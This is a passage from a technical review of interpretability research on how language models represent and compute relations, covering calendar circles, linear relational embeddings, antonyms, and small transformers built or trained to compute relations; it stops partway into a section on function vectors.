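GPT-2's representations of the weekdays form a circle, but the model cannot do calendar arithmetic. Engels and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". GPT-2 answered 8 of 49 correctly, and guessing would get about 7 right. Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On similar questions about months, GPT-2 scored 10 out of 144, Mistral 125 and Llama 143.

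To test whether the two larger models used their circles, Engels and colleagues changed the hidden state at the day's name. They set its position on the circle to that of another day and replaced the rest of the state with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole hidden state with one from a prompt about the other day. In Mistral, they also tried positions inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended mainly on the angle. Later layers therefore use the circle to identify the day named in the question. This does not show that they find the answer by rotating around the circle, because any method of counting days would need the starting day as an input.

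Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a different method in Llama 3.1 8B. When asked for the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later converts 14 to *February*. It does the addition in layer 18 at the last token of the prompt, but a circle for the answer appears at that token only in layers 22 to 25.

Feucht and colleagues tested this by copying part of the hidden state from questions about months into ordinary addition problems. In more than 60% of cases, the model then gave the predicted sum, such as 14, or that number plus 100. It never answered with a month. The copied states also differed between sums of 9 and 21, although both lead to September. Rotation around a circle of twelve months would lose this difference, because twelve steps return to the starting point.

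The addition uses circles that represent numbers, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. On the circle with period 10, 4 and 14 have the same position. Just 28 units in the feed-forward part of layer 18 perform most of the addition, and removing them reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Llama uses the same units for months, weekdays and hours. Feucht and colleagues tested only questions that count forwards, so a model might answer "the day before Tuesday" in another way.

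## Affine maps fitted to relations inside language models

Hernandez and colleagues studied how a language model gets from the hidden state for one word to the prediction of another. Plots and probes show how a model arranges its hidden states, but they don't show this step. For each relation, Hernandez and colleagues approximated the model's computation with an affine map. They call such a map a linear relational embedding (LRE), after a 2001 scheme by Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton that represents each relation by a matrix.

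### Fitting the map

In the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", the subject is *Miles Davis* and GPT-J's answer is *trumpet*. Let **s** be the hidden state at the last token of the subject after an early or middle layer. Let **o** be the hidden state at the last token of the prompt after the final layer, from which the model computes its output scores. With the rest of the prompt fixed, **o** depends only on **s**, so **o** = F(**s**), where the function F covers all the attention and feed-forward steps in between.

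Over a small enough range, any smooth function is close to an affine map. The rates at which the coordinates of **o** change with the coordinates of **s** form a matrix called the Jacobian, J, which has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns in GPT-J. For a state **s** close to **s**₀,

F(**s**) ≈ F(**s**₀) + J(**s** − **s**₀)

An approximation made at *Miles Davis* may not work for other musicians, so Hernandez and colleagues averaged over eight subjects. For each one, they computed the Jacobian with the other seven subjects and their answers at the start of the prompt, which makes the relation clear to the model. The LRE is then

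LRE(**s**) = βW**s** + **b**

where W is the average of the eight Jacobians Jᵢ, **b** is the average of F(**s**ᵢ) − Jᵢ**s**ᵢ, and β is a single number.

β would be 1 if the map were derived from calculus alone, but W then underestimates how much the output changes. For four relations, Hernandez and colleagues found that the actual change between two subjects was on average 2.5 to 4.3 times the change W predicts. They suspect layer normalisation is the cause, but the output would also change more than predicted if the function were nearly flat at every subject and steeper between them. For example, if the output rises along an S-shaped curve from −0.9 to 0.9 as the input goes from −1 to 1, with a slope of 0.27 at both ends, multiplying that slope by the distance of 2 predicts a change of 0.54 instead of 1.8.

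Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, explain why this matters for the answer. With **b** adjusted to match β, the LRE is the average of

F(**s**ᵢ) + βJᵢ(**s** − **s**ᵢ)

The F(**s**ᵢ) part does not depend on the subject. If β is too small, that part dominates, and the map gives much the same answer for every subject. Averaged over all relations, Hernandez and colleagues' maps agreed with GPT-J 17% of the time when β was 0, which removes the subject. Agreement was 43% when β was 1 and 59% when it was 2.25, the value they chose for GPT-J.

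The Jacobian contains much more information than eight pairs of states because it records how the model responds to a change in any direction. Linear regression on the eight pairs can learn only from the few directions in which those subjects differ. Hernandez and colleagues tested each map on subjects outside the eight, so a good score cannot come from memorising the examples.

### Which relations fit

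The data cover 47 relations and more than 10,000 pairs, including facts, common sense, word forms and social biases such as the gender associated with an occupation. Hernandez and colleagues kept only the pairs that the model itself got right. They measured faithfulness, the share of subjects for which the LRE and the full model give the same top token. It was over 60% for almost half of the relations. Some of the results for GPT-J were:

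| Relation | Different answers in the data | Faithfulness | Success of edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective to comparative | 57 | 98% | 94% |
| Verb to past tense | 76 | 95% | 97% |
| Country to capital | 24 | 88% | 99% |
| Adjective to antonym | 95 | 69% | 86% |
| Country to currency | 23 | 58% | 98% |
| Company to headquarters | 163 | 21% | 49% |
| Person to father | 968 | 7% | 28% |
| Company to chief executive | 287 | 6% | 31% |

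For the relation between a company and its chief executive, no method that Hernandez and colleagues tried matched GPT-J's answers more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J correctly named at least 69 chief executives. Most of the relations with the worst fit have names of people or companies as answers. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there are too many possible names for the model to encode linearly at one layer, so it may find the answer in several nonlinear steps.

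Simpler maps did worse for every type of relation. One applied the output matrix directly to **s**, and another added the average difference between **o** and **s**, an idea taken from research on vector arithmetic in late layers. The offset's low score is weak evidence about the relations themselves, because a middle layer and the final layer may represent the same information in different directions, which an offset cannot correct for.

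Faithfulness can also be misleadingly high, because it compares only the first token of each answer. Rohweder and colleagues at first measured 100% faithfulness for two relations whose answers are years, but the model and the map had both produced only the space before the number. The scores fell to 74% and 79% after a correction. In the relation between people and their universities, the model's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) therefore compared affine maps in four models with a baseline that always gives the relation's most common answer. The maps scored 33 to 37 percentage points higher, so repeating a common answer does not explain most of their success.

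Agreement might also arise if the map picked up information that the model does not use. To test this, Hernandez and colleagues used the map to edit subjects. To make GPT-J answer *guitar* for Miles Davis, they took the final state **o**′ from a prompt about the guitarist Cat Stevens and added

Δ**s** = W⁻¹(**o**′ − **o**)

to the state for *Miles Davis*. The edit succeeded if *guitar* became the model's top token. A full inverse of W would greatly magnify its weakest directions, which are mostly noise, so they inverted only the strongest ones.

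These edits succeeded 81% of the time on average, and for most relations they succeeded more often than the map's prediction matched the model's. They also worked about as well as replacing the whole state for *Miles Davis* with the one for *Cat Stevens*. The map therefore identifies differences between subjects that determine the model's answer. But the edited state passes through all the model's later layers, so the edits' success does not show that those layers are linear.

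### Opposites

For antonyms, the LRE agreed with GPT-J on 69% of the adjectives for which GPT-J gave the expected antonym, about 64 of the 100 in the data. The standard deviation was 7 percentage points across 24 random choices of the eight examples. The map took its input from layer 8 of 28. Repeating one answer would almost always fail, because the 100 adjectives have 95 different antonyms. A shared prefix such as *un-* could not earn credit for a wrong word either, because all 95 antonyms begin with different tokens in GPT-J.

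This result is consistent with the proof that no offset can represent opposites, because an LRE also contains a matrix. It doesn't even have to meet the conditions for an affine map that swaps words within one space. Its input is a state from layer 8 and its output is a state from the final layer. To give the right answer for both *hot* and *cold*, it is enough that

βW(**s**(*hot*) − **s**(*cold*)) ≈ **o**(*cold*) − **o**(*hot*)

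where **o**(*cold*) is a final state that makes the model output *cold*. The two sides belong to different layers, so W does not have to reverse any vector within a single space. Nor can we ask whether applying the map twice returns the original word, because its output is not a valid input.

The proof about copying and opposites doesn't apply to a single LRE either. It concerns a network where only an added vector selects the task, but Hernandez and colleagues fitted a separate map for each relation, using only prompts for that relation. The prompt changes the attention weights, so it can change W too. In the earlier two-coordinate example, W could be the identity for copying and diag(−1, 1) for opposites.

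The antonym edits used more directions of W than the edits for any other relation, about 243 on average compared with 68 for capitals. This would make sense if each scale, such as temperature or height, had its own direction. But it is weak evidence, because the number came from a search for the best edits and may also depend on how many answers a relation has.

The 69% figure combines all the adjectives, so it doesn't show how often one map gave both *cold* for *hot* and *hot* for *cold*. Fitting a map to some pairs and testing it on other pairs in both orders would measure this.

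### What the early layers add

An LRE takes as input the subject's hidden state after the model's early layers have processed it. When Hernandez and colleagues fitted the same kind of map to the subject's embedding instead, faithfulness was much lower. The good fit therefore depends on the early layers, which include nonlinear feed-forward steps.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, call this early processing subject enrichment. They applied the model's output matrix to the hidden state at the last token of a subject and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For *Iron Man*, these included *Marvel*, *Tony* and *Stark*. They then measured what share of the 50 appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. In GPT-2 and GPT-J, the share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, compared with 4% and 12% for the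 average of the subject's token embeddings. This method gives only a rough picture of a hidden state, especially in early layers.

The early feed-forward layers add most of the information at the subject's last token. Geva and colleagues tested this by removing the output of either the feed-forward layers or the attention layers at that token, ten layers at a time. In GPT-2, removing the early feed-forward outputs reduced the share of related tokens by about 88%, while removing the attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%.

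The model still has to select the right item. When Geva and colleagues prevented the last token from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the correct answer fell by up to 60%. In GPT-2, the output of an attention layer at the last token already ranked the final answer first in 68% of prompts. For these prompts, that answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own state, so attention does much more than copy the state's most prominent token. When these layers were given an early version of the subject's state instead, their output ranked the final answer first up to 50% less often.

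This sequence helps explain how an affine map can replace so many layers. The model may use highly nonlinear computation to look up that Miles Davis played the trumpet, but it may have finished by the middle layers. Reading *trumpet* from the subject's state may then require little more than a linear map, because the attention heads' OV matrices act linearly on that state if the prompt fixes which tokens the heads read.

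Hernandez and colleagues' maps worked about as well on states from prompts that contained only the subject as on states from prompts that named the relation first, such as "The capital of France is". The maps therefore did not rely on the early layers seeing the relation and looking up the capital specifically. Hernandez and colleagues also tried to distract GPT-J, for instance by stating twice that the capital of England is Oslo before asking for it again. The model gave the true answer in only 2% of such cases, while an LRE applied to the subject's last mention ranked it first in 54%. The subject's state thus often contained the fact even when the model did not output it.

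For opposites too, GPT-J may have added information about *cold* to the state for *hot* by layer 8, in which case the LRE only has to read it. Or the state may contain only the temperature scale and the value "high", and later layers may reverse the value. An affine map can approximate either process, so the LRE's faithfulness doesn't show which one occurs. Geva and colleagues studied facts about people, places and things, so their experiments don't answer this question for adjectives.

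### Multiplying, adding and sharing maps

Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, tested whether the LRE needs both its matrix and its added vector. They adapted BATS, the analogy test with 40 relations, to prompts for GPT-J. On 14 relations between word forms, such as a noun and its plural, W**s** alone had 90% faithfulness and the full LRE had 95%. On the other relations, W**s** scored 40% and the full LRE 61%. Maps that only add a vector failed on word forms. Because of a data-processing problem, they did not test gradable antonyms such as *clean* and *dirty*.

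One comparison in Llama-7b covered plurals and the colours of things in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese. For plurals, W**s** scored 56% and the full LRE 68%. For colours, W**s** scored 19%, adding **b** alone 45%, and the full LRE 70%. An added vector can favour colour words in general, which helps when there are few possible answers. It helps less with plurals, because each noun has a different plural.

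The success of W**s** shows that a separate added vector is unnecessary, but it doesn't rule out a shared offset for plurals. As with static embeddings, a matrix can imitate an offset if all the vectors share a large component. Xia and Kalita's results therefore don't quite establish their conclusion that the model encodes relations between word forms by multiplication rather than addition.

Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, applied each relation's LRE to the subjects of every other relation and scored the results against the true answers instead of the model's own. The maps often worked on relations with similar answers, which they should not do if each represented only its own relation. For example, the maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a personal characteristic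 were interchangeable, with scores of around 65%. The occupation map did better on characteristics than the characteristic map did.

The map for a word's first letter also worked on superlatives, probably for the simpler reason that *tallest* can begin with the same token as *tall*. This is another reason to be cautious about high scores on word forms.

Christ and colleagues conclude that these maps extract broad properties, such as gender or country, instead of representing specific relations. They also found a group of antonym relations, including those for adjectives and nouns, whose maps worked on one another's subjects. "Opposite" is a different kind of property from "country" because there is no short list of opposites to choose from. A map that works for both adjectives and nouns must use something that different pairs of opposites have in common. This could be a reversal that applies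 to many scales, or a common way in which the early layers store a word's opposite.

The maps also share much of their structure. Storing 47 separate matrices for GPT-J takes about 788 million numbers. Christ and colleagues trained a compressed system with under a million numbers that could generate all 47 maps, and its maps gave more correct answers than the originals. But part of that success was memorisation. In an extended set of 79 relations, the compressed maps gave the right answer for 42% of new subjects, compared with 30% for always guessing the most common answer. The system could also generate maps for relations it had not seen, but only if they closely resembled relations from its training. Arithmetic was an exception, as training on relations such as "plus 6" and "minus 3" let the system generate maps that were 96% accurate for other additions and subtractions.

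### Is linearity a property of the relation or the subject?

The wide range of scores suggests that some relations are more linear than others. Alternatively, the scores could mainly reflect how much information about each subject the model has already stored in the state that the LRE takes as input.

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) found that factual relations tended to be more linear when their subjects and objects appeared together more often in the training text. They measured linearity by the success of edits, because faithfulness can look high when a model often repeats one token. In the OLMo models, edit success correlated at 0.82 with the average number of joint appearances, compared with 0.66 for how often the subject appeared and 0.59 for the object.

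Merullo and colleagues found that edits succeeded more than 90% of the time, on average, for relations whose pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B's training, 2,000 times in GPT-J's and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B's. They also checked versions of the two OLMo models saved during training. The threshold was about the same early and late, so linearity followed the number of examples more closely than the stage of training.

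Merullo and colleagues did not change the training text, so something else that frequent pairs have in common, such as well-known subjects, could be the cause. They also found that a model can complete a relation correctly even when the linear map fitted to it works poorly. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but edits made with the map succeeded for only 44%. Each star had appeared with its constellation only about 21 times on average in the training text.

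The same relation can also be more linear in one model than in another. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B a sentence and a question about it, such as what language or tense the sentence was in. They trained a linear classifier to predict the model's answer from its hidden state for the sentence alone. This method, called relational linear probing, trains the classifier to match the model's probabilities for all possible answers, not just the top one.

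For language, the classifier's agreement with the model was 0.98 out of 1 in Llama but 0.62 in Gemma. It could identify language and tense from early layers, but it identified whether a sentence was true best in the middle layers. Replacing "true or false" with "valid or invalid" or "yes or no" made little difference in Llama but a substantial one in Gemma. An LRE came close to the classifier only on truth, so a low LRE score does not prove that the information is missing or nonlinear. But the classifier learned from thousands of sentences and chose from at most 20 answers, which is much easier than producing the right word from the whole vocabulary.

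Rohweder and colleagues made the most direct attempt to separate the subject from the relation. In OLMo 3 7B, the LRE agreed with the model on 87.5% of capitals but only 7.5% of fathers. To predict such differences without using the relation, they built an "entity lens". For countries, they computed Jacobians from prompts of the form "France is known for", averaged them over several countries and applied the result to the state of each test country. This ranks the tokens the model is likely to produce about that country. They then checked how highly the lens ranked the model's answer to a specific question about the country, such as what its capital is.

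Across 28 relations, the median ranking correlated at 0.74 with the LRE's faithfulness. In six other models, the correlation ranged from 0.43 in GPT-J to 0.69 in Gemma 2 9B. In OLMo, the number of times the subject and object appeared together in the training text correlated with faithfulness at only 0.46. This is well below Merullo and colleagues' 0.82, but they measured the success of edits and counted appearances differently.

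The lens was less accurate for relations with very few or very many possible answers. Maps for a name's gender did better than it predicted, presumably because choosing between two answers is easy, while maps for fathers, mothers and chief executives did worse than predicted. Within single relations, the lens also poorly predicted which facts the LRE would get right, with a median correlation of 0.24. Rohweder and colleagues attribute this partly to first tokens such as "University" and to names that the model confuses. For example, the lens gave *Jewish* and *Israel* for the actor Barry Sobel, which fit the rabbi Henry Sobel. The weak correlation still leaves a gap in the evidence, since a fact's prominence in the subject's state should matter within a relation too.

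They also split the LRE into its added vector, which they call the anchor, and the part that depends on the subject, then combined the anchor from one relation with the subject part from another. They used 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, such as Australia. With the capital anchor, the map gave the correct capital for 12 countries, whether the subject part came from the capital relation or the largest-city relation. With the largest-city anchor, replacing the largest-city subject part with the capital one reduced the number of correct largest cities from 12 to 8. Neither anchor alone produced any correct city. For these two relations, the anchor mostly determined the kind of answer, while the subject part supplied information about the country that was useful for both.

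For facts, the evidence favours an explanation based on the subject's state, but the relation matters too. With countries as subjects, faithfulness in OLMo was 100% for languages, 88% for capitals and 40% for currencies. An LRE seems to work when the early layers have already made the particular answer prominent in the subject's state, and it is less likely to err when there are few possible answers. Rohweder and colleagues mention theoretical work on facts in which a small feed-forward network selects one attribute from a subject's combined attributes, so retrieving even stored information may require a nonlinear step.

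The experiments on exchanging anchors left out adjectives because "hot is known for" is not a sensible prompt, so the exchange remains untested on antonyms. It worked between capitals and largest cities, but it could not work between copying and opposites. If one subject part and one anchor correctly copy both *hot* and *cold*, the same subtraction as in the earlier proof shows that no other anchor can make that subject part give both opposites. An LRE that gets both opposites right must therefore have a different W from one that copies both words, so W must encode part of the relation.

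## Transformers built or trained to compute relations

A language model that can both repeat *hot* and give its opposite must change its computation depending on the task. Researchers study how it could do this by designing small transformers by hand or training them on invented data. A hand-designed transformer shows that a mechanism is sufficient, while training one shows that gradient descent, the usual training method, can produce the mechanism. Neither shows that a large language model uses it, because a large model could use many other mechanisms and is trained on much more varied text.

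### A switch made of two units

Let *p* be a word's pole, with 1 for *hot* and −1 for *cold*. Let *t* be the task, with 0 for "copy" and 1 for "opposite". No affine network can produce the right answers for both tasks from these two numbers, but two ReLU units can:

output = *p* − 2[ReLU(*p* + *t* − 1) − ReLU(−*p* + *t* − 1)]

| Word | Task | First unit | Second unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
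| *hot* (1) | copy (0) | 0 | 0 | 1 (*hot*) |
| *cold* (−1) | copy (0) | 0 | 0 | −1 (*cold*) |
| *hot* (1) | opposite (1) | 1 | 0 | −1 (*cold*) |
| *cold* (−1) | opposite (1) | 0 | 1 | 1 (*hot*) |

The part in square brackets acts as a gate. When *t* is 0, it equals zero for any pole between −1 and 1, so the output is *p*. When *t* is 1, it equals *p*, so the output is *p* − 2*p* = −*p*. The switch also works for milder words. If *warm* has a pole of 0.5, its opposite gets −0.5, which would suit *cool*. Poles larger than 1 are copied incorrectly, with 1.5 becoming 0.5, but normalisation helps limit the size of the hidden state.

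This formula fits into one feed-forward layer. The residual stream already carries *p*, the first matrix and its constants compute the two sums, and the second matrix multiplies the units by −2 and 2. One ReLU unit would be enough if the task vector also shifted the pole, as in the exclusive-or formula. With GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU that many models use, the switch still reverses *p* exactly, and copying gives about 0.91 and −0.91 instead of 1 and −1.

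If pairs of opposites differ in many directions, the network needs two units for each dimension of the space those directions span, however many pairs there are. Reversing a 100-dimensional space takes 200 units. According to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a feed-forward layer typically has four times as many units as the hidden state has coordinates. That would be 16,384 units in GPT-J. The switch therefore needs only a small fraction of the layer's units, provided the model keeps a word's pole separate from the information about which scale the word belongs to.

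### Selecting an attention head

Attention can instead make a nonlinear choice between two linear maps. Suppose one head copies the word, while another head's OV matrix reverses the pole and keeps the scale, like diag(−1, 1) in the earlier example. If the heads give the word attention weights *a* and *b*, they write (*a* − *b*)*p* to the pole coordinate at the last token. For copying, *a* should be close to 1 and *b* close to 0, and the reverse for opposites.

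Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, prove that a design of this kind can retrieve facts for any number of relations, using one head per relation. The prompt is a subject followed by a relation. Each head gives the higher attention score to the subject if the relation is the head's own, and otherwise to the relation token, which contains nothing for the head to copy. Multiplying the scores by a large number makes the softmax put nearly all its weight on the higher-scoring token.

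The number of heads limits this method. GPT-J has 448 heads, too few for each of thousands of relations to have its own, although similar relations might share one. Ravfogel and colleagues also give a version with only two heads per layer. It rules out half of the remaining relations at each layer, so it needs 1 + log₂ *R* layers for *R* relations. The size of a head also matters, because a head with 128 internal dimensions can reverse at most 128 independent directions.

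### Multiplying the task by the word

Modern transformers often replace ReLU with SwiGLU, as *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* (2025) notes. A SwiGLU unit computes two weighted sums of the hidden state, passes one of them through a smooth function and multiplies the results. If one sum reads the task and the other reads the pole, the product is zero for copying and proportional to *p* for opposites. Subtracting the right multiple of it leaves

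*p* − 2*tp*

which is *p* when *t* is 0 and −*p* when *t* is 1. One such unit does the work of two ReLU units, and it copies poles of any size correctly. In return, each unit needs an extra set of weights for the second sum.

### Looking up stored pairs

A feed-forward layer can also store opposites as a list. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write the layer as

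FF(**x**) = *f*(**x**Kᵀ)V

where *f* is the nonlinear function. Each row of K is a key, which determines how strongly an input activates one unit, and the matching row of V is the value that the unit adds to the output. For opposites, *hot* and *cold* would each have their own key and value.

A list doesn't require opposites to follow any pattern. It can map both *quiet* and *soft* to *loud*, and *loud* to either of them. But it can't handle a word that isn't on it, and the simplest version needs one unit for every combination of word and relation. For 10,000 words and 50 relations, that would be 500,000 units, more than GPT-J has in all 28 of its layers.

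Many units in real feed-forward layers respond to recognisable patterns, but the layers do not work as simple lists. Geva and colleagues examined a 16-layer language model with 4,096 units per layer. For each of 160 randomly sampled units, graduate students looked at the 25 training texts that activated it most. They found at least one repeated pattern for every unit, such as texts ending in "substitutes" or texts about television shows. But a typical input activated hundreds of units in each layer. In at least 68% of cases, the token ranked highest by the layer's output was not the top-ranked token of any single unit. If a model stores opposites this way, each pair may depend on many units, each of which may contribute to many pairs.

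### What depth adds

The two-unit switch needs the pole and the task at the same token. For a prompt such as "The opposite of hot is", the model therefore has to identify the word and the task, apply the map and output the answer. One layer can do all this if the word's embedding already contains its pole and the last token already indicates the task. Attention brings the word to the last token, and the feed-forward part then applies the switch.

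Ordinary prompts usually require more layers. Early layers may have to combine several tokens into one word or use context to determine a word's sense. If a head responds only when the task is "opposite", an earlier layer has to carry information about the task from "opposite" to "is" before the head computes its attention weights. If the prompt gives only examples, such as "hot → cold, up → down, dark →", the model first has to compare the words in each pair. Once it has reversed the pole, it may need a further step to favour *cold* over other words on the same side of the scale, such as *chilly*.

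Depth matters even more when a question chains relations. Ravfogel and colleagues consider questions such as "Who is the mother of the wife of *x*?", where each of *R* relations is an arbitrary one-to-one map among *N* subjects. For a chain of *k* relations, they give two designs with *k* layers. One looks up each step in a feed-forward layer with about *N* × *R* units. The other stores the answers to all chains in each subject's embedding, so the embedding must grow in proportion to *R*ᵏ. They also prove that a transformer that must answer immediately can't avoid large requirements of this kind. If it can write out the intermediate names, one layer is enough for any *k*, because each name becomes a new input with its own embedding.

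A chain of opposites is easier, because two reversals cancel. The two-unit switch outputs a pole in the same form as its input, so repeating it in *k* layers would reverse the pole *k* times without a larger embedding.

### Storing the answers in the embedding

If the embedding of *hot* already contains a code for *cold*, a model can read out that code instead of reversing anything. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that one layer can answer every question about *N* subjects and *R* relations in this way. Each subject's embedding has one block of coordinates per relation, and each block holds a code for the answer, consisting of 6 log₂ *N* numbers, each 1 or −1. For *hot*, one block might hold the code for *cold* and another the code for the French word *chaud*.

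Attention combines the subject's embedding with a number that identifies the relation, and a small feed-forward network then keeps only the matching block. For each coordinate *v*, it computes

ReLU(*v* − *g*) − ReLU(−*v* − *g*)

where *g* is 0 in the block for the requested relation and at least 2 in all the others. If *g* is 0, the result is *v*. If *g* is 2 or more, both ReLU inputs are negative and the result is 0. This is the same gate as in the two-unit switch, with *g* in place of 1 − *t*, but here it selects an answer instead of reversing a pole. The proof allows any one-to-one relation, including involutions and longer cycles.

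To test whether training finds this solution, Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random relations among 4,096 subjects. They kept the attention weights equal, so attention could not select the relation. For 16 relations, the hand-built design needs 1,153 coordinates per embedding, but the trained models learned all 65,536 facts with only 128. When the researchers froze the embeddings at random values and trained only the other weights, the models needed 512. In the models with trained embeddings, a separate linear map for each relation could recover almost all the answers from the subject embeddings, even for subjects not used to fit the map.

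They then replaced every fact with a new random one and computed subject embeddings that encoded the new answers. With all other weights unchanged, the models answered a substantial share of the new questions correctly. The feed-forward layer could not have stored the new facts, which did not exist during training, so it must have learned a general way to select the answer for a relation.

Mistakes in smaller models fit the same explanation. A model with 48 coordinates answered 59% of the questions correctly, and 84% of its errors were correct answers for the same subject but a different relation. With *hot*, the equivalent mistake would be giving a synonym when the prompt asks for the opposite. By chance, only 0.37% of errors would be of this kind. In a model with frozen embeddings and similar accuracy, the share was 39%.

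Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for stored answers in five pretrained language models, using 42 relations about people, companies, buildings, films and programming languages. For each relation, they trained an affine probe to predict the output vector of the answer's first token from the subject's hidden state. For relations about people, the probe at the best layer ranked the right token first 58% to 66% of the time, depending on the model. The mean reciprocal rank for these relations averaged 0.69 at the best layer and 0.44 at the embedding, so a large part of the information appears only after some processing. On a different, human-compiled set of facts, the probes answered 53% to 55% of the questions correctly in three models, compared with 14% to 18% for always giving a relation's most common answer.

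These probes add to the evidence from LREs that answers can often be read linearly from a subject's hidden state. But Ravfogel and colleagues did not alter the pretrained models to test whether the feed-forward layers select among stored answers, and they did not include antonymy among the relations.

### Learning an offset

When a relation runs in only one direction, a small transformer can learn to compute it with an offset. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a model with one layer, one attention head and 128-dimensional embeddings. The data described two groups of ten invented entities, with the same pattern of relations in both groups. A special token, *f*, linked each entity in the first group to its counterpart in the second.

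The model learned to name counterparts that were missing from its training data. Attention copied information about the entity to the token *f*, and the residual stream added it to the vector for *f*, so that

target ≈ source + **f**

As the answers improved during training, the step from the source's embedding to the target's output vector became closer to parallel with **f**. By default, Minegishi and colleagues held out only one counterpart pair out of ten, but the ability also emerged with 100 entities.

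Whether a model learned the mapping depended heavily on its size and training. Models with 64-dimensional embeddings almost never succeeded. Those with 128 or 256 dimensions were more likely to, but learning was harder again at 512. In one setting, the model learned the mapping but lost it as training continued.

Minegishi and colleagues did not train *f* to map the second group back to the first, so they did not test whether the model could learn a swap.

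Minegishi and colleagues found a partly similar pattern in two Gemma 2 models, using prompts about invented symbols. In the later layers, the hidden states of counterparts moved closer together while the right answer became more probable. This is weak evidence for an offset, since many kinds of map could bring counterparts closer. They acknowledge that much of their evidence is correlational.

Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*, prove that gradient descent can train a one-layer transformer with softmax attention and normalisation to compute a relation by adding an offset. In the simplest form of their model, the vector **a** represents the task, such as naming a country's capital, and the sign of the vector **b** identifies the country. The two countries have the vectors 0.1**a** + **b** and 0.1**a** − **b**, and their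 capitals have the vectors **a** + **b** and **a** − **b**. Adding **a** to a country's vector gives 1.1**a** ± **b**, which is closest to the vector of the right capital.

The training data determine whether the transformer learns to extract **a** cleanly from a prompt. Bu and colleagues prove that training on question-and-answer sentences can make the error as small as desired. A model trained on lists of example pairs also picks up the **b** parts of the examples, which interfere with the new word. In a simulation, this model's error stayed at 20%.

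The theory does not cover opposites, because the answer in this model always has the same sign of **b** as the word, and an opposite would need the other sign. Bu and colleagues limit their claims to some factual tasks with single-token answers.

### Learning a swap

Training can also produce a matrix that exchanges words. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) studies transformers with attention but no feed-forward layers. The training sequences consist of token pairs, and each common token has a usual partner. A matrix C maps each common token's embedding to its partner's, and the partner's back to the token's, so it is a linear involution on these embeddings.

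A model can predict the second token of a pair either by applying C or by finding an earlier appearance of the first token and copying what followed it. In a two-layer model with one head per layer, C appeared in the output weights well before the model learned to copy from context. Musat and colleagues prove that, once the model has learned C, copying from context receives less training signal, because C already gives the right answer for common tokens in most cases. For example, if 10% of tokens are rare and 10% of common tokens appear with an unusual partner, copying from context gets about 19% of the signal it would otherwise.

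Gradient descent can therefore find a linear swap easily when swapping reduces the training loss. But the theory assumes perpendicular token embeddings. A matrix can then memorise any set of pairs, so C does not show that a model could learn a general rule for opposites and apply it to new words. The experiment also did not include a task that required the model to repeat the token instead of swapping it.

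Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, tested whether models could infer missing facts from their reverses. They trained 12-layer transformers with 206 million parameters on facts about 1,000 invented families. For half of the families, they left out every fact about who someone's mother or father was, though these followed from the facts about children and spouses. All the models learned their training facts perfectly, but only some of those trained with strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, inferred nearly all the missing ones.

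Kim and colleagues then looked for a matrix M for each relation such that the score

**s**ᵀM**o**

is close to 1 if the subject **s** and object **o** have that relation, and close to 0 otherwise. In a successful model, this probe was more than 95% accurate in the middle layers. Transposing the matrix for "husband" gave one that worked for "wife", as it should, because exchanging **s** and **o** has the same effect as transposing M. For a symmetric relation such as antonymy, M could equal its own transpose.

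Offsets worked only for "husband" and "wife", which name the two directions of one relation, so one can use **v** and the other −**v**. For the other relations, both offsets and LREs were right about a third of the time or less, no better than guessing within the family. Kim and colleagues conclude that the model represents relations bilinearly, through products of subject and object coordinates, rather than linearly.

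But **s**ᵀM**o** is also the dot product of Mᵀ**s** and **o**, so choosing the object with the highest score is the same as applying a linear map to the subject and finding the person whose hidden state best matches the result. The comparison was also uneven because Kim and colleagues fitted M to the relations among 1,250 people within one layer, while the LRE averaged Jacobians from 10 examples and had to predict the final layer. So the low LRE scores do not show that these relations are nonlinear. Kim and colleagues have not verified how common this structure is in large pretrained models.

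## Experiments that insert a task into a running model

Researchers can test how a large language model handles a task such as "give the opposite" by adding a vector for that task to the model's hidden state while it processes an unrelated prompt. If the model then answers *hot* with *cold*, the vector was enough to trigger the task. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) distinguishes task vectors, which come directly from the residual stream after the model has read some examples, from function vectors, which combine the outputs of a few selected attention heads.

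### Building a function vector

Todd and colleagues first tried the simpler method of averaging hidden states. They gave GPT-J prompts with several pairs of opposites followed by a new word, and averaged the hidden states at the last token after layer 12. They then added this average to the hidden state at the last token of zero-shot prompts, which contain a word but no examples. With this addition, GPT-J gave the right antonym for 24.3% of the words.

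They got a stronger vector by looking for the attention heads that carry the task:

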